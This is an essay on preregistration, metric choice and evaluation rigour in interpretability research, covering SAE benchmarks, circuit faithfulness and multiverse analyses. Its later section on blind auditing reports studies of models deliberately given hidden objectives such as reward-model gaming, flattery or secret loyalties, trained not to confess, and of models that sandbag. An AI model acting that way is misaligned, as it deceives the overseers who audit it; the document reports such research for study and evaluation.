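The hypothetical study below tests whether SAEs are better than simpler methods at discovery. An outside group takes 300 collections of labelled texts and plants a pattern in each that gives away the label, such as a question mark at the end of texts with one label. A language model agent then gets an hour with each method to find the pattern.

| Item | Entry registered on 15 January 2027 |
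|---|---|
| Already seen | All methods' scores on Model A, layer 12, with 40 exploratory datasets |
| Claim | SAEs reveal unknown patterns in text more often than simpler methods do |
| Construct | The ability to find a pattern that nobody has named |
| Model and layer | Model B, due for release in February; the layer halfway through |
| Data | 300 new datasets; the outside group keeps the answers |
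| Metric | Share of giveaways named in the agent's first five suggestions, according to a judge model that doesn't know which tool the agent used |
| Baselines | Logistic regression on word counts; text search |
| Tuning budget | 20 settings per method, tried on the exploratory datasets only |
| Random-network control | The same SAE design, trained on a copy of Model B with random weights |
| Seeds | 101, 102 and 103; a giveaway counts as found if at least two of the three runs name it |
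| Decision rule | Success if the 95% intervals for the SAE's lead over both baselines and the control all lie above 10 percentage points. Failure if any of them lies wholly below 10. Otherwise unresolved. |
| Fallback metric | Two people replace the judge model if it agrees with them on fewer than 90 of 100 answers from the exploratory datasets |
| Consequence | After a failure, the team reports it in the abstract and withdraws the claim |
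| Deadline | 30 June 2027, with no second SAE design |

The number of datasets comes from a short calculation. Let *d* be the SAE's lead over another method, *D* the share of datasets on which exactly one of the two finds the giveaway, and *n* the number of datasets. Then

standard error of *d* = √[(*D* − *d*²) / *n*]

Suppose *D* is 0.30, and the SAE alone succeeds on 69 of the 300 datasets while text search alone succeeds on 21. The SAE leads by 48 datasets, or 16 points, with a standard error of about 3 points. The 95% interval runs from 10.1 to 21.9 points, so the SAE just passes this comparison. It would fail with a lead of 11 datasets or fewer, and the result would be unresolved with a lead of 12 to 47.

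The SAE will pass this comparison about nine times in ten if its true lead over text search is 20 points, and about one time in ten if it has no lead. The result can therefore count against the SAE as well as for it. Because the SAE has to beat both baselines and the control, each added comparison makes a lucky success less likely, whereas trying several metrics and keeping the best makes one more likely.

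The condition for switching to the fallback metric, human judges, is about the judge model, not the SAE. If the team could switch whenever the results "seemed unreliable", it could switch whenever the SAE lost. The team also checks the judge model before running any method on the new datasets.

A plan may need to cover the case where every fallback fails. Shi and colleagues' main test required estimating how two models' distances relate. They allowed themselves at most four listed estimators, and each had to pass a check on artificial data before they could use it. None passed, so they didn't run the test.

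### Checking the record

The time stamp should come from someone outside the team. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" means the researchers wrote each prediction to a file and stored its time and hash in their own repository. (A hash is a short code, computed from a file, that changes if anyone edits the file.) The paper says that these are local records, not a third-party registry. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the time of its freeze to the second, 09:16:03 on 26 October 2026, but that record is also in the researchers' own repository.

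A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody else received the hash, but not when the team wrote the file. Posting the plan on OSF gives it a date recorded by a third party, and Kurtulush also links to a copy in the Internet Archive. That takes minutes, so a team has little excuse for relying on its own timestamps.

Readers also have to check what was preregistered, as a retraction in 2024 showed. Protzko and colleagues had reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings in social psychology replicated very well when researchers used rigorous practices, including preregistration. The journal retracted the article partly because they had said their analyses were preregistered, but their preregistration didn't cover the analyses behind the title's claim. A reader of an interpretability paper should confirm that the plan names the metric used in the abstract and that the registered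 rule gives the reported verdict.

Sometimes readers can't check yet. Shi and colleagues have published most of their frozen plans but are withholding ten files for now.

### Logging changes

Researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans. Only two had no deviations, and only one of the other 25 disclosed all of its deviations. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) argues that a deviation can be justified. If a team discovers that its planned analysis rests on a false assumption, following the plan would give a worse answer. Changing the analysis makes the test less severe, but it may make the conclusion more valid.

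Readers can weigh that trade-off only if they know when the team made the change and what results it had seen by then. Here are two entries from the invented study's log.

| | Permitted change | Forbidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 March 2027 | 2 April 2027 |
| Change | Two people replace the judge model | Count the agent's first 20 suggestions instead of its first five |
| Reason | The judge model agreed with people on 84 of the 100 trial answers, and the plan required 90 | Real users would read more than five suggestions |
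| Known at the time | Scores on the exploratory datasets only | All results: the SAE leads text search by 2 points under the old metric and by 17 under the new one |
| Verdict | Follows the registered rule, with the new judges | The team reports a success |

The last entry in the log breaks the preregistration because it uses the metric chosen in April to turn a failure into a success. The reason for the change may well be true. Users may read 20 suggestions, and perhaps the team should have thought of that in January. But the team should still report the failure, give the 17-point lead as an exploratory result, and register the 20-suggestion metric for a new set of datasets.

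*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of why merging trained models sometimes ruins them, follows this pattern. It revised its plan after the first main result. It kept the verdict under the old rules and fixed new hypotheses and pass criteria for the next experiments before any of their data was available. Of the 14 predictions in the original study, seven held, four failed and three had split results.

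Corrections to a preregistered plan should leave the original visible. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) had a plan that misdescribed how someone else had calculated a published error score. The paper kept the plan as written and added an entry to its list of deviations, which gives the correct description and notes that no measured value or test changed.

Some deviations from the plan are too small to matter. Shi and colleagues' planned comparison of two versions of their code failed "by its letter" because of differences of less than one part in a trillion, and they accepted it after seeing the result. A more serious deviation is that, in one network experiment, they looked at two runs per condition before they fixed the tolerance for calling two networks similar. They list both among twelve deviations, so readers can decide which ones to worry about.

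### Shortcuts in explanation scores

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows what registered tests can add to the dispute over automated interpretability. It examines whether a judge could score well without reading the description of a latent. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked words in a text fit that description. In stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, the texts where the latent is inactive usually have more marks than the texts where it is active. A rule that counts marks, and is given the number in the inactive texts, gets a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive texts) of 0.969. The language models that had served as judges get 0.838.

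Giving the rule the number of marks gives it an advantage, so Chen looked for a version that gets that number from the test itself. One version scored 0.905, but Chen had found it after seeing the data. Chen then froze it and ran it on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 against the judges' 0.844, so almost none of its accuracy had come from choosing it after seeing the data. On 27 tests of latents from another model, Gemma, the rule scored 0.044 higher than the judges, with an interval from −0.134 to 0.171, and Chen reports that comparison as unresolved.

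Chen registered further tests in several sets and wrote out the possible outcomes for each set in advance. Many of the tests use Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of answers. Here it predicts how active a latent is on each word.

| Question | Rule fixed in advance | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Jev predict activity better than GPT-4 did, on 400 neurons? | A sign test on the difference in correlation | 0.197 against 0.160 | "Significantly higher" |
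| Does the way Neuronpedia crops its texts change which latents score best? | Harm if Jev's ranking follows the cropping more closely than it follows a ranking from clean texts, with an interval that excludes 0 | Correlations of 0.51 and 0.73 | "Ranking harm not shown" |
| Does a small model trained on these texts rely on a shortcut? | It keeps at least half its score with a blank description and loses at least half on clean texts | It kept 12% with a blank description | "Not shown" |
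| Do the marks favour one of two SAEs by as much as their published gap of 0.03? | Yes if the difference is at least 0.03 and its interval excludes 0; equal to within the gap if the interval lies inside ±0.03 | −0.028, with an interval from −0.041 to −0.015 | "Not resolved" |

The last outcome meets neither condition, even though the interval clearly excludes zero, because −0.028 is slightly too small for the first and the interval extends too far for the second. Without the rule, an author could have described this result as a substantial bias or a negligible one.

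Failing to detect harm doesn't show that there is none. Chen tested the harm rule by planting a cue in half of the latents' texts, and the rule detected no harm in any of 200 trials. But there was little harm to detect, because the cue raised the scores while barely changing their order. Nobody yet knows how well the rule would detect a real reordering.

The shortcut test had a different weakness. A model that was always given a description in training may do badly with a blank one simply because blanks are new to it. When Chen trained the same model without descriptions, it reached 83% of the full model's score, which suggests that the texts reveal much of the answer. Chen keeps the registered verdict and reports the 83% beside it. Readers may reasonably give more weight to the 83%, and they can see that it didn't come from the test Chen committed to.

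Chen also lists the analyses that weren't registered, and admits that one registered comparison, with a current language model, was never done. The preregistration file will become public only when the paper is published, so for now readers have to trust Chen's account of the order of events.

### Predictions about converging models

Shi and colleagues' predictions concern a disagreement about metrics. Earlier researchers had found that larger language models represent captions more similarly to how vision models represent the matching images. Other researchers calibrated the similarity scores by correcting them for the level that randomly paired images and captions would reach. One score, CKA, then largely stopped rising with model size, and these researchers concluded that the models were converging only in a local sense.

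Shi and colleagues suspected that the calibration caused the loss. The random level of CKA depends on the model, and if it rises with model size faster than the score does, the calibration can remove a real trend. They could estimate the random level from each model separately, which let them make predictions before they compared any language model with a vision model.

For the LLaMA-1 family, they predicted that calibration would lower the correlation between model size and CKA by at least 0.10. The correlation fell from 0.68 to −0.85. But with only three model sizes, even a perfect ordering would arise by chance one time in six, and they don't treat this as a confirmatory test.

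They registered a confirmatory test on seven Pythia models, which failed because the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. As their plan required, they then left out three tests that depended on it.

The failure counts against the simple prediction that calibration lowers the trend, but much less against the explanation, which doesn't imply a lost trend when the raw score grows faster than the random level, as it did in Pythia. That defense could easily be an excuse, since the researchers learned how fast the score grew only by measuring it. But they had also frozen a conditional forecast of which of two models would rank higher after calibration, given their raw scores. The forecast made a prediction in 352 of 357 Pythia comparisons, and all 352 were correct. A team that expects its effect only under certain conditions should register those conditions too.

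### Experiments on people

Interpretability researchers who study how people use models began preregistering their experiments earlier. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw a simple model with its workings displayed, and others saw a model with more inputs or hidden workings. People were better at predicting the simple, transparent model's output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them, and seeing its workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes.

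These results separate three things that "interpretable" might mean, and a team that chose its metric after seeing them could have reported only the first. Preregistration also suits such experiments, because a team can't quietly rerun a study with thousands of paid participants until the results improve.

### Is machine learning a poor fit?

Søgaard and colleagues' sceptical philosopher objects more broadly that much work on language models starts from curiosity about how a model behaves rather than from a hypothesis. If preregistration becomes a mark of quality, supervisors may steer students towards safe, confirmatory projects. Researchers could also search the literature for an old hypothesis that fits their new result and present it as the one they set out to test.

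The sceptic imagines two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect a technique to beat its rivals but find that a rival does better. Ann publishes that finding as though she had expected it, while Bob keeps adding datasets until his favourite wins. Ann has misdescribed her reasoning, but her result is more useful than Bob's. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers should be free to turn a registered study into an exploratory one, as long as they relabel it.

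Van Miltenburg and colleagues can accept most of this, since they say exploratory research doesn't require preregistration. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the field is confirmatory. Most interpretability research probably isn't, and it would gain little from preregistration. But disputed claims, such as whether SAEs beat probes or find more than a text search does, suit preregistration well because they are comparisons with a definite answer.

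Hofman and colleagues' small trial gives some support to both sides. Five of the six students saw clear value in registering. But registering evidently didn't teach three of them what it is for. When the researchers asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, these three described steps that would reuse the test data, and two of them thought they could keep updating the registered plan.

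It is too early to say whether researchers in this field report failures more honestly in registered studies than in others. The 2026 studies are encouraging, because nearly all of them list predictions that failed, but these are only the studies that someone chose to write up. A team can keep a plan private on OSF for up to four years and on AsPredicted indefinitely, and a plan in a private code repository may never become public. If ten teams register a test of SAEs and only the three with good results publish, the published results can be misleading even if each paper is faultless. If teams publish their plans on the day of registration, or set a fixed date for their release, outsiders can count the registered studies that were never published.

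## Safeguards for exploratory research

Preregistration requires a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. Many interpretability researchers are at an earlier stage, where they study a model's activations without knowing what they will find or how to measure it. They change metrics often, and a rule against this would mostly stop them from learning. But a sceptical reader still needs some reason to believe their results.

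### Should early research have fixed metrics?

Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* for leaving early research free of fixed metrics. Any single number hides most of the data behind it. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four datasets that look very different when plotted but share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. Researchers in a mature field know what their standard metrics leave out, but interpretability researchers don't yet know this about theirs, and they still debate whether "features" are the right thing to look for. Metrics also work best for choosing between a few known hypotheses, and in a young field the right one may not be among them. For example, a physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy in the 1800s would not have considered nuclear physics.

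Olah and Jermyn give an example from their own team's work. The team tried a change to SAE training called tanh regularisation, and the summary statistics looked very promising. When the researchers later inspected the features, they saw that the statistics were misleading. They gave up a good result by dropping the metric, so this change of metric clearly wasn't goalpost moving.

"Reflections on Qualitative Research" proposes replacing statistical significance with the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells are convincing even if he also looked at hundreds of dull things and never mentioned them. Trying many metrics matters much less when each is very unlikely to produce the pattern by luck. If the chance is one in a billion per attempt, a thousand attempts raise it only to about one in a million.

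Showing that the structure comes from the model is harder. Olah and Jermyn warn that saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of a picture a network relied on, can look highly structured simply because the picture is. The single-word latents that SAEs find in random networks raise the same problem.

Potts answered in 2026 that new ideas have more trouble breaking into a field without benchmarks. An unfashionable method that does well on a public benchmark will probably get a hearing. Without one, popular groups get attention whatever they do, and everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. He thinks this happened with SAEs. In 2024 Anthropic turned up the latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and got Claude to mention the bridge in all its answers. Anthropic didn't compare this with simple prompting. By Potts's account, the demonstration still led the whole field to commit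 to SAEs, and most negative evaluations had little effect until influential SAE researchers became critical too.

He accepts that benchmarks can also keep people refining old ideas, and his remedy is to make new ones often. His group built AxBench in a few months on a very small budget. (He also admits to some sour grapes, since Anthropic gets attention without benchmarks and his group mostly doesn't.)

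The bridge example suggests that each side is partly right. Those answers made it clear that the latents had something to do with the bridge, so the demonstration had the kind of structure Olah and Jermyn look for. A striking observation can show that something is there, but a claim that one method beats another needs a comparison, so the demonstration was still poor evidence that SAEs steer better than prompts.

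Olah and Jermyn's position implies that a researcher may change metric whenever a closer look at the data shows that the old one is misleading. Potts's position implies that she should then offer the new metric as a test that can also be applied to rival methods. She can do both, but a difficulty arises when she wants others to rely on a result she found while still choosing how to measure it.

### Reporting every defensible choice

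One solution is to report every reasonable analysis instead of choosing one, as in the multiverse analysis that Bell and Kampman recommend. Steegen and colleagues proposed the method for psychology in 2016.

Research on circuits shows why this is useful. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly does a particular job. To test one, researchers ablate the rest of the network, which means overwriting its activations so that they no longer carry information specific to the input. They then compute

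faithfulness = 100% × (the circuit's preference for the right answer) / (the full model's preference)

The best-known circuit is the one GPT-2 supposedly uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave the milk to" with "Mary". The original paper reported a faithfulness of 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the circuit again with other ablations. These overwrote activations with either an average or values from another sentence, in whole components or single connections, and at every word or only at certain positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

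Even the order of the arithmetic changed the result. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating the circuit's percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

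Not all of this variation is arbitrary. One of Miller and colleagues' examples is a tiny network, compiled from a known program, that computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, but copying in its value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only when the ablation sets it to zero. When Miller and colleagues judged three circuit-finding algorithms against the correct circuit for the ablation used, all three recovered it perfectly. A multiverse should therefore include only analyses that answer the same question.

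Since those 2024 results, researchers have tested how much the circuits themselves change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the data 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Changing the search settings could reduce it much further. In one Llama model, on a task about predicting a later year, one circuit's overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.086. Yet each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, as did four of the other five circuits in that comparison. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

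In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer a less worrying explanation, that different circuits can do the same job. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones. In every model but the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the rules. They also found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

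The largest multiverse analysis so far suggests the opposite. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of seven choices on GPT-2 and the task with the names, taking every option from published code. He turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen analyses disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of analyses) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it in late layers.

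The 73% figure depends heavily on the mix of analyses. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and one of the four metrics accounted for 52% of those that did. The statements also mentioned the circuit's size, which varied enormously. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, disagreement fell to 27%. That is still a lot for a document auditors are supposed to rely on, but the result comes from one small model and one task.

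Mahale argues that his circuits don't share a mechanism because they don't succeed on the same examples. He measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and got 0.015. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two circuits that each get 95% of examples right will agree on about 90% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. A low kappa may therefore mean only that the circuits fail on different examples. Makou and colleagues tested more directly whether parts of one circuit work in another.

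A multiverse analysis can also be as small as two metrics. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied components that attend to the previous word and repeated the analysis with a second metric. A footnote was enough to report that the findings about when these components appear during training held up, but those about where they are in the model did not.

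Running a complete multiverse can replace the requirement to choose a metric before the results, since the researcher no longer picks one. Somebody still has to decide which analyses are defensible, and a person defending a claim could fill the list with favourable ones, so it helps to take the options from earlier work, as Mahale did. Researchers also still need to argue that the metrics measure the capability in question, because if 90% of the metrics on a list measure the wrong thing, their agreement is weak evidence. A multiverse doesn't commit anyone to accepting failure either. Mahale did that separately by registering a rule that at least 80% of the analyses had to give the same statement, even under the most lenient standard.

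### Searching for a planted answer

Researchers can also hide something in a model and ask other people to find it. In the 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams found the planted objective, which was to get high scores from the reward models used in training. Four teams are too few to show whether SAEs helped more than a search of the training data would have. If the teams were independent, three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%.

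*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the exercise into a benchmark with far more trials. Its co-authors include Marks, who had denied that sparse probing tests SAEs. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained it not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

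| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools used the model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The agent may have used them badly, and Sheshadri and colleagues found some evidence for this, as tools that revealed good evidence often failed to help the agent. They also applied the SAEs to activations from 50 generic prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour that appears only in special contexts. These are reasons to try a better agent or better prompts on the same benchmark, but not to count this result as a success for SAEs.

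A more basic problem is that a planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How well interpretability tools worked still varied widely with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data, as might happen naturally, than when they added them afterwards. Quirks were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model. The researchers left SAEs out of their main results because SAEs gave little valid signal.

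*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model with a planted behaviour should also keep its general abilities, and that its text and activations should still look natural. According to the paper, the 2025 exercise reported only how reliably the model showed the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says nobody knows whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

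Using published findings as the known answers causes different problems. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 could rediscover human researchers' findings about six circuits. The agent seemed to do well, but when they asked the model directly about the GPT-2 names circuit, it listed the components and their roles from memory. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. One component that researchers had labelled a "previous-token head" attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 new examples.

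Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly fell until shuffled data made up more than 70% of the mixture. Either the agent remembered part of the answer or it could still detect the pattern despite the noise. A test isn't blind if the agent may have already read the answer, even if nobody gives it the answer during the experiment.

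A well-run blind test largely replaces the requirement to choose the metric early, because researchers can't adjust their methods towards an answer they don't know. This protection ends when they learn the answer. In the blind test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team looked for models that deliberately underperform. SAEs were among the methods that showed promise, but the team tried them only after the test, when it knew which models were underperforming. The paper states this openly, and readers should treat the SAE results as a reason to run another blind test.

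Blinding can't show that finding a planted quirk measures the ability to find real deception. That claim needs an independent argument, and the results on training methods make it harder to provide one. A blind test has the advantage over most interpretability metrics of producing definite failures, but a method's defenders can still blame the agent or the model's training. Whether they accept the failure depends on what they committed to beforehand.

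### Letting someone else choose the metric

If the people who built a method don't choose its test, they can't pick one to suit it. Public benchmarks offer only partial protection, because a team can still choose among them after seeing its scores, and the people who create a benchmark may have a stake in the outcome. AxBench, for example, tested a method of its own, which beat SAEs but lost clearly to prompting. That doesn't make the benchmark unfair, but readers should know about it.

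An outsider's metric can also be a bad one, as with the two SAEBench tests that failed Chanin's audit. A good rank can also miss something important. Makou and colleagues report that a method called EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on MIB, a shared benchmark for interpretability methods. The same method produced the circuit with an overlap of 0.086 in Méloux and colleagues' study, after a change of settings. A benchmark that is older than the results helps show that the team didn't choose its metric after seeing them, provided the team used no other benchmarks. It can't replace the argument for the metric, and it doesn't determine what the team will do if its method ranks poorly.

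Opponents can do better by designing a test together, which is called adversarial collaboration. Nanda and Marks, who drew different conclusions from sparse probing, could look for a test where they agree on how likely each result would be if either view were correct. Suppose they agree that an SAE with the right concepts would win 80% of the time and one with the wrong concepts 10% of the time. Anyone who was 50% confident that the SAE had the right concepts should then be 89% confident after a win and 18% confident after a loss.

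Such an agreement could meet all three criteria, except that the two sides may share a mistake. Before Chanin's audit, for example, both might have accepted a test that rewards barely trained SAEs. The agreement is also a plan fixed in advance, so it belongs at the end of a period of exploration, but the researchers don't have to plan the exploration itself.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the checking should continue after publication. It starts from two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a network learns group operations, which are rules for combining things, like addition on a clock face. A third paper later found that both accounts were partly right, but that the experimental methods behind them made them impossible to compare. The two teams might have found this out sooner if each had run the other's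 tests.

Their proposal, published at the ACL conference, is an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines and revise them as evidence came in. Software would trace which assumptions each claim depends on and warn people following the claim if one of those assumptions turned out to be false.

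That last feature would be particularly useful for judging changes of metric, because authors have little reason to downgrade their own successes when a metric turns out to be bad. If the platform had existed when Chanin's audit appeared, it could have flagged every claim that rested on a TPP score. Dated posts would also help show when somebody first proposed a metric. The platform would give critics a place to challenge the argument for a new metric, but it couldn't supply that argument or make a team accept a bad result.

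The platform is still only a proposal, and Lan and colleagues say that it depends on active users, whom they don't yet have. They describe it as a kind of extension of LessWrong, the online forum where much of the influential work on SAEs appeared. Potts complained that well-known insiders decided which criticisms of SAEs people took seriously, and a platform that gives weight to expert support could have the same problem. Anonymous reviewing, which Lan and colleagues want to try, might reduce it.
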